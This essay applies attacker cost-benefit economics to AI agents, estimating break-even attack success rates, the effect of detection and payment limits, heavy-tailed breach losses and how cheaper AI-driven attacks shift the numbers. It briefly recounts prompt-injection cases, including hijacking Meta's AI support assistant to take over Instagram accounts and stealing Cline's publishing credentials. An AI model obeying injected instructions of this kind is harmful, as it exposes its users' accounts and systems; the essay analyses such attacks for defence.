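Suppose each attempt costs an attacker 5 cents and a success brings in $500. Like the invoice figures, these numbers are made up. The attacker breaks even at a success rate of 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 attempts cost $500 and produce one success on average. If nobody were attacking, the same company could accept a failure rate 2,000 times higher.

The formula shows whether attacks pay, but not how much they cost the victim. A thief might sell a stolen customer file for $500 and leave the company with a $50,000 bill. To include that bill, the company can add a term to the first formula:

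*f* × *L* + *a* × *p* × *D* < *B*

Here *a* is the number of attempted attacks per ordinary use, and *D* is the damage from a successful one. With one attempt per 1,000 uses, a 1% success rate and $50,000 of damage, attacks cost the company an average of 50 cents per use. That is half of the $1 benefit, so the system may still look worthwhile. But each 5-cent attempt earns the attacker an average of $5, so he has good reason to make more. Ten times as many attempts would cost the company $5 per use. Unlike the failure rate *f*, which stays much the same however profitable the errors are, *a* depends on the attacker's profit.

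### One discovery, many victims

So far, each success robs a single victim. But if an attacker finds a wording that hijacks one company's AI agent, it may also work on other companies that use the same model. If it works on 10,000 victims at $500 each, finding it is worth $5 million. The search then pays if each attempt has a better chance of finding it than

$0.05 / $5,000,000 = 1 in 100 million

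The attacker also has to deliver the finished attack, but at 5 cents each, 10,000 messages cost only $500.

By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 million attempts without a success to confirm that the rate was this low. At 5 cents each, these attempts would cost $15 million, three times what the attacker could steal. The factor of three doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. With *N* victims, the break-even rate is *c*/(*NG*), so the test needs 3*NG*/*c* attempts, which cost 3*NG* at *c* each.

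A company can rarely afford to prove that its system is this hard to attack. It usually gains more by making attempts more expensive, catching attacks sooner or limiting what a successful attack is worth.

### Detection and limits on losses

Suppose the system blocks an account after five failed attempts, and the attacker has to spend $20 on a new one. Five attempts now cost him $20.25, or about $4 each instead of 5 cents, and the break-even rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.8%. Blocking accounts has this effect only if he has to search for a working attack on the company's own system. If he can practise on a downloaded model or an account of his own, he may need only one attempt against the company.

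Detection also limits how often he can reuse an attack. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, modelled a thief who uses the same software flaw on one organisation after another until someone notices how he gets in and the manufacturer repairs it. Let *d* be the chance that a theft exposes the flaw. The thief can always commit the first theft, has a chance of 1 − *d* of being able to commit a second, and (1 − *d*)² of a third. The average number of thefts is therefore

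1 + (1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)² + … = 1/*d*

If each theft has a 1% chance of being detected, a thief can use a flaw to rob 100 victims on average. Doubling that chance to 2% halves the number to 50, and so halves the flaw's value to him, even if the police never catch him. Schechter and Smith therefore recommend that victims share what they learn about an attack, and they expect thieves to avoid organisations known for doing so.

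An automated attack may reach all its victims before anyone can release a fix. Detection then helps mainly if the victims can still stop the thief from collecting the money. A limit on payments is more dependable because it works even if nobody notices the attack. The table shows how these changes affect the example.

| | Gain from one working attack | Break-even success rate per attempt | Clean attempts needed to confirm it |
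|---|---|---|---|
| One victim | $500 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 victims | $5 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| Detection after an average of 100 victims | $50,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Same detection, and a limit of $5 per victim | $500 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

If the limit is lower than the cost of an attempt, the attacker loses money even when every attempt succeeds. The purchase-order check on invoices comes close to this. But if the company allows an extra 5% for delivery charges, a supplier can overcharge by $50 on a $1,000 order. At 5 cents per attempt, cheating is then profitable if it works more than once in 1,000 attempts, unless the supplier is afraid of losing the contract.

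### Attackers who don't want money

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users taught it to write racist posts. They gained nothing that would count in a calculation of an attacker's profit. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that Microsoft could have prevented much of the trouble by having people review the new training data and each updated version of the model. This review would have cost little compared with the embarrassment to Microsoft.

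Schechter and Smith note that competitors and terrorists can benefit from the damage itself, whether or not they manage to steal anything. For such attackers, the relevant limit is their budget. Someone willing to spend $10,000 at 5 cents per attempt can make 200,000 attempts. To keep the chance that any of them succeeds to 1%, the company needs a success rate per attempt of about

0.01 / 200,000 = 1 in 20 million

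A limit on payments doesn't protect against an attacker who wants to delete files or publish private messages. The company has to estimate how likely such an attacker is and how much harm they could do. If there is a 1% chance each year that one appears, and they would certainly succeed and cause $2 million of damage, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. A small retailer might reasonably put the chance much lower, but a hospital, newspaper or government department probably shouldn't.

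### When a few losses dominate

The formulas above use average losses, which are a good guide when most losses are of similar size. For cyberattacks and data leaks they are not. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 incidents since 2000 in which organisations lost control of personal records. Among incidents of more than about 70,000 records, the share that involved at least *V* records fell in proportion to

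1 / *V*^0.7

An incident ten times as large was therefore only about five times as rare (10^0.7 ≈ 5). Incidents in each tenfold range of sizes, such as 1 million to 10 million records, account for about twice as many records in total as those in the range below. The average never settles, because an even larger incident eventually pulls it up again. If the pattern continued without limit, the average would be infinite. The pattern also makes the total grow faster than the number of incidents, so doubling the number of incidents multiplies the typical total by about 2.7, even if security hasn't become any worse.

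Suppose a company's losses follow the same pattern and start at $1,000. Half of them are below about $2,700. The average depends on the largest possible loss:

| Largest possible loss | Average loss | Highest failure rate for a $1 benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $24,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| $1 billion | $208,000 | 1 in 208,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the losses reach $1 million, but they make the threshold almost nine times as strict. A company with 20 recorded losses would have about an 85% chance of never having seen one that large, so its records would probably make the system look much safer than it is.

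In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) accept that no real loss is infinite, since the world has only so much money. But they warn that assuming an upper bound can give varying or misleading results, as the table illustrates. A limit that payment software enforces caps the losses themselves, so the company can calculate an average it can rely on, at least for stolen payments.

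Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analysed 2,253 American data breaches and found instead that a log-normal distribution fitted their sizes best. Under this distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, and the average size is finite but still a poor guide to a typical case. The median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records, while the fitted curve implies an average roughly 200 times as large. Edwards and colleagues also say that, for the largest breaches, their curve is indistinguishable from the one Maillart and Sornette found.

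Contrary to many news reports, they found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over ten years. When they simulated breaches with no trend, the number of exposed records still rose by 282% from one year to the next in 17.6% of cases. A company that tightens or relaxes its threshold after one unusual year may therefore be reacting to chance. Their forecast of the cost of American breaches over the following three years ranged from $3.9 billion to $179 billion, depending on chance and on how the cost of a breach grows with its size.

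The newest study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), uses insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. The researchers had a language model pick out more than 150 events that each hit several organisations. Events with ten times as many victims were about 5.5 times as rare, much as in the data from before 2009, though a log-normal distribution fitted about equally well. They estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest one in their data, with losses of around $200 billion, should happen about once every 206 years. They find this fairly reassuring, since insurers have coped with natural disasters of that size. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years when they repeated it on resampled data. The claims also date from before most companies used AI agents.

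None of these studies measures losses from AI errors, but they give good reason not to base a threshold on the average of a few past incidents. A company can instead limit the chance of a loss it couldn't survive. If its losses follow the pattern in the table, about 0.16% of successful attacks will cost at least $10 million. To keep the chance of such a loss below 0.1% a year, it can accept an average of about 0.6 successful attacks a year. With 100,000 attempts a year, the success rate can be at most about 1 in 160,000.

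### Is 99% a failing grade?

Vendors often advertise that their filters catch 95% of prompt injections. Willison replied in June 2025 that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade", and he doesn't think 99% is good enough either. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases, which programmers can prevent completely by separating commands from user input. Willison argues that if that protection worked only 99% of the time, nothing that relied on a database would be safe.

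If each attempt costs an attacker 5 cents and a success gains him $500, he breaks even when 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A filter that stops 99% of attempts lets 1 in 100 through, which is a hundred times the break-even rate. The attacker needs about 100 attempts, costing $5, to steal $500. If the same wording always gets through, he can reuse it once he has found it.

The filter still raises the average cost of a success from 5 cents to $5, which is enough to deter anyone who would gain less than that. It would also be good enough if each attempt cost more than $5, or if a payment limit kept the gain below $5. So 99% is too low for an agent that can empty a bank account, but it may be high enough for an agent that can do very little harm.

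In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley ask why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though so many have weak security. They answer that someone who attacks people in large numbers has to make a profit on average. An attacker who knows the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get into that customer's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

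Suppose the dog's name opens one account in 10,000 and each account yields $500. A million names are then worth $50,000, but if it takes $2 of someone's time to find each name, they cost $2 million. A few customers would lose money if anyone tried this, but nobody who wants a profit would try it.

Herley adds two other obstacles: finding profitable victims and collecting the money. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to cover his costs. He then needs a clue that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else, and clues that good are hard to find. Collecting the money is hard because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "mules", people who pass the money on in a form that the bank can't recover. A thief with thousands of stolen passwords may be able to use only a few because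 he can't recruit enough mules.

Decent evidence supports this view. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded software vulnerabilities, and people had registered only about 1% of the package names that AI models invented. Willison (2026) had predicted a disaster for coding agents in 2026 on the scale of the Challenger space shuttle accident, but acknowledged in May that it still hadn't happened.

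Smaller attacks have happened, though. Willison describes how hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link them to a new email address. The attempt cost almost nothing and the accounts were valuable, so one could have predicted the attack from the economic argument. In another case, a researcher showed that an attacker could use prompt injection to steal the credentials for publishing new versions of the coding tool Cline. Cline was slow to respond, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version. It installed another program, OpenClaw, on users' computers but did nothing worse, so the attacker may not have been after money.

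The argument also relies on averages over many users, and some users are far from average. Herley wrote in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that when wealth is concentrated, an attacker who spends effort on each victim should ignore nearly everyone. The attacker will concentrate on the rest, so a company with $50 million in an account its AI agent can use shouldn't set its threshold by what happens to the average internet user.

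### Judging the whole system

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need an AI model that resists attack, because they can often protect the system around it more cheaply. Training a model to resist altered inputs can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power and usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Their formula shows how much accuracy is worth giving up. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy and *q* the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that attacks fool the resistant model no more often than ordinary inputs do, and that all errors cost the same. The resistant model is then worth having, before its extra training cost, if it loses less accuracy than

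*q* × *A*

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the resistant model can be at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

The result changes a good deal if attacks cost more than ordinary errors, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge they often do. If a successful attack costs *r* times as much, their equation gives a limit of

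*r* × *q* × *A* / (1 − *q* + *r* × *q*)

When *r* is 10, the resistant model is worth having even at 86.3% accuracy.

A bigger problem is that the formula treats the share of attacks as fixed. The share may be 1% now because few attackers have noticed the system. If attacks prove profitable and it rises to 10%, the resistant model is worth having at 85.5% accuracy even when all errors are equally harmful. A company that chose the ordinary model based on the share it measured before launch could regret it within months. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of decisions, which would help the company notice such a rise if the checkers can recognise the attacks.

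Raff and colleagues' advice about the rest of the system is sounder, because most of it makes attacks less profitable. Asking for a credit card at sign-up raises the cost of an attempt. Retraining the model every few months can shorten the time an attack keeps working, and so reduce the number of victims. In one of their cases, criminals in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face check, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office should have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key. A face-recognition model ten times harder to fool might only have slowed the fraud, since such a large gain would pay for many attempts.

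Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models many other businesses rely on. They advise these organizations to make their riskiest models resistant to attack too, because each has determined attackers or a lot to lose.

### When attacks become cheap

The economic argument is weakest where AI can do the work that used to make an attack too expensive. If an AI agent could find a dog's name for 3 cents instead of $2, a million names would cost $30,000 and still be worth $50,000. Exploiting the bank's security question would then be profitable, even though the question itself would be no weaker.

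Lower costs also make it easier to find profitable victims. An attacker whose costs fall by a factor of 100 can break even with one success in 2,000 attempts instead of one in 20. The clue he uses to pick victims then needs to be only five times as common among profitable victims as among other people, instead of 500 times. An agent that reads people's public posts might well find a clue that good. Attackers would then have reason to target people they used to ignore because they had too little money.

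Collecting stolen money may not get cheaper as fast as attacks do. If a thief still needs a money mule for each bank transfer, cheaper attacks will mostly leave him with more passwords than he can use. Florêncio and Herley's argument should therefore apply best to ordinary bank fraud, and worst where software can both carry out the attack and take the money through irreversible transfers, most clearly with cryptocurrency. In Anthropic's simulated search of smart contracts, the agent already roughly broke even at a cost of $1.22 per contract.

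Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how far AI has reduced the full cost of an attack, from choosing the victim to collecting the money. A company that expects to use a system for three years should therefore allow for much cheaper attempts by the third year. If the cost of an attempt falls from 5 cents to half a cent, the break-even success rate for a $500 gain drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Attacks on a system that was just secure enough when the company bought it would then succeed at ten times the break-even rate, even if the system hadn't changed.
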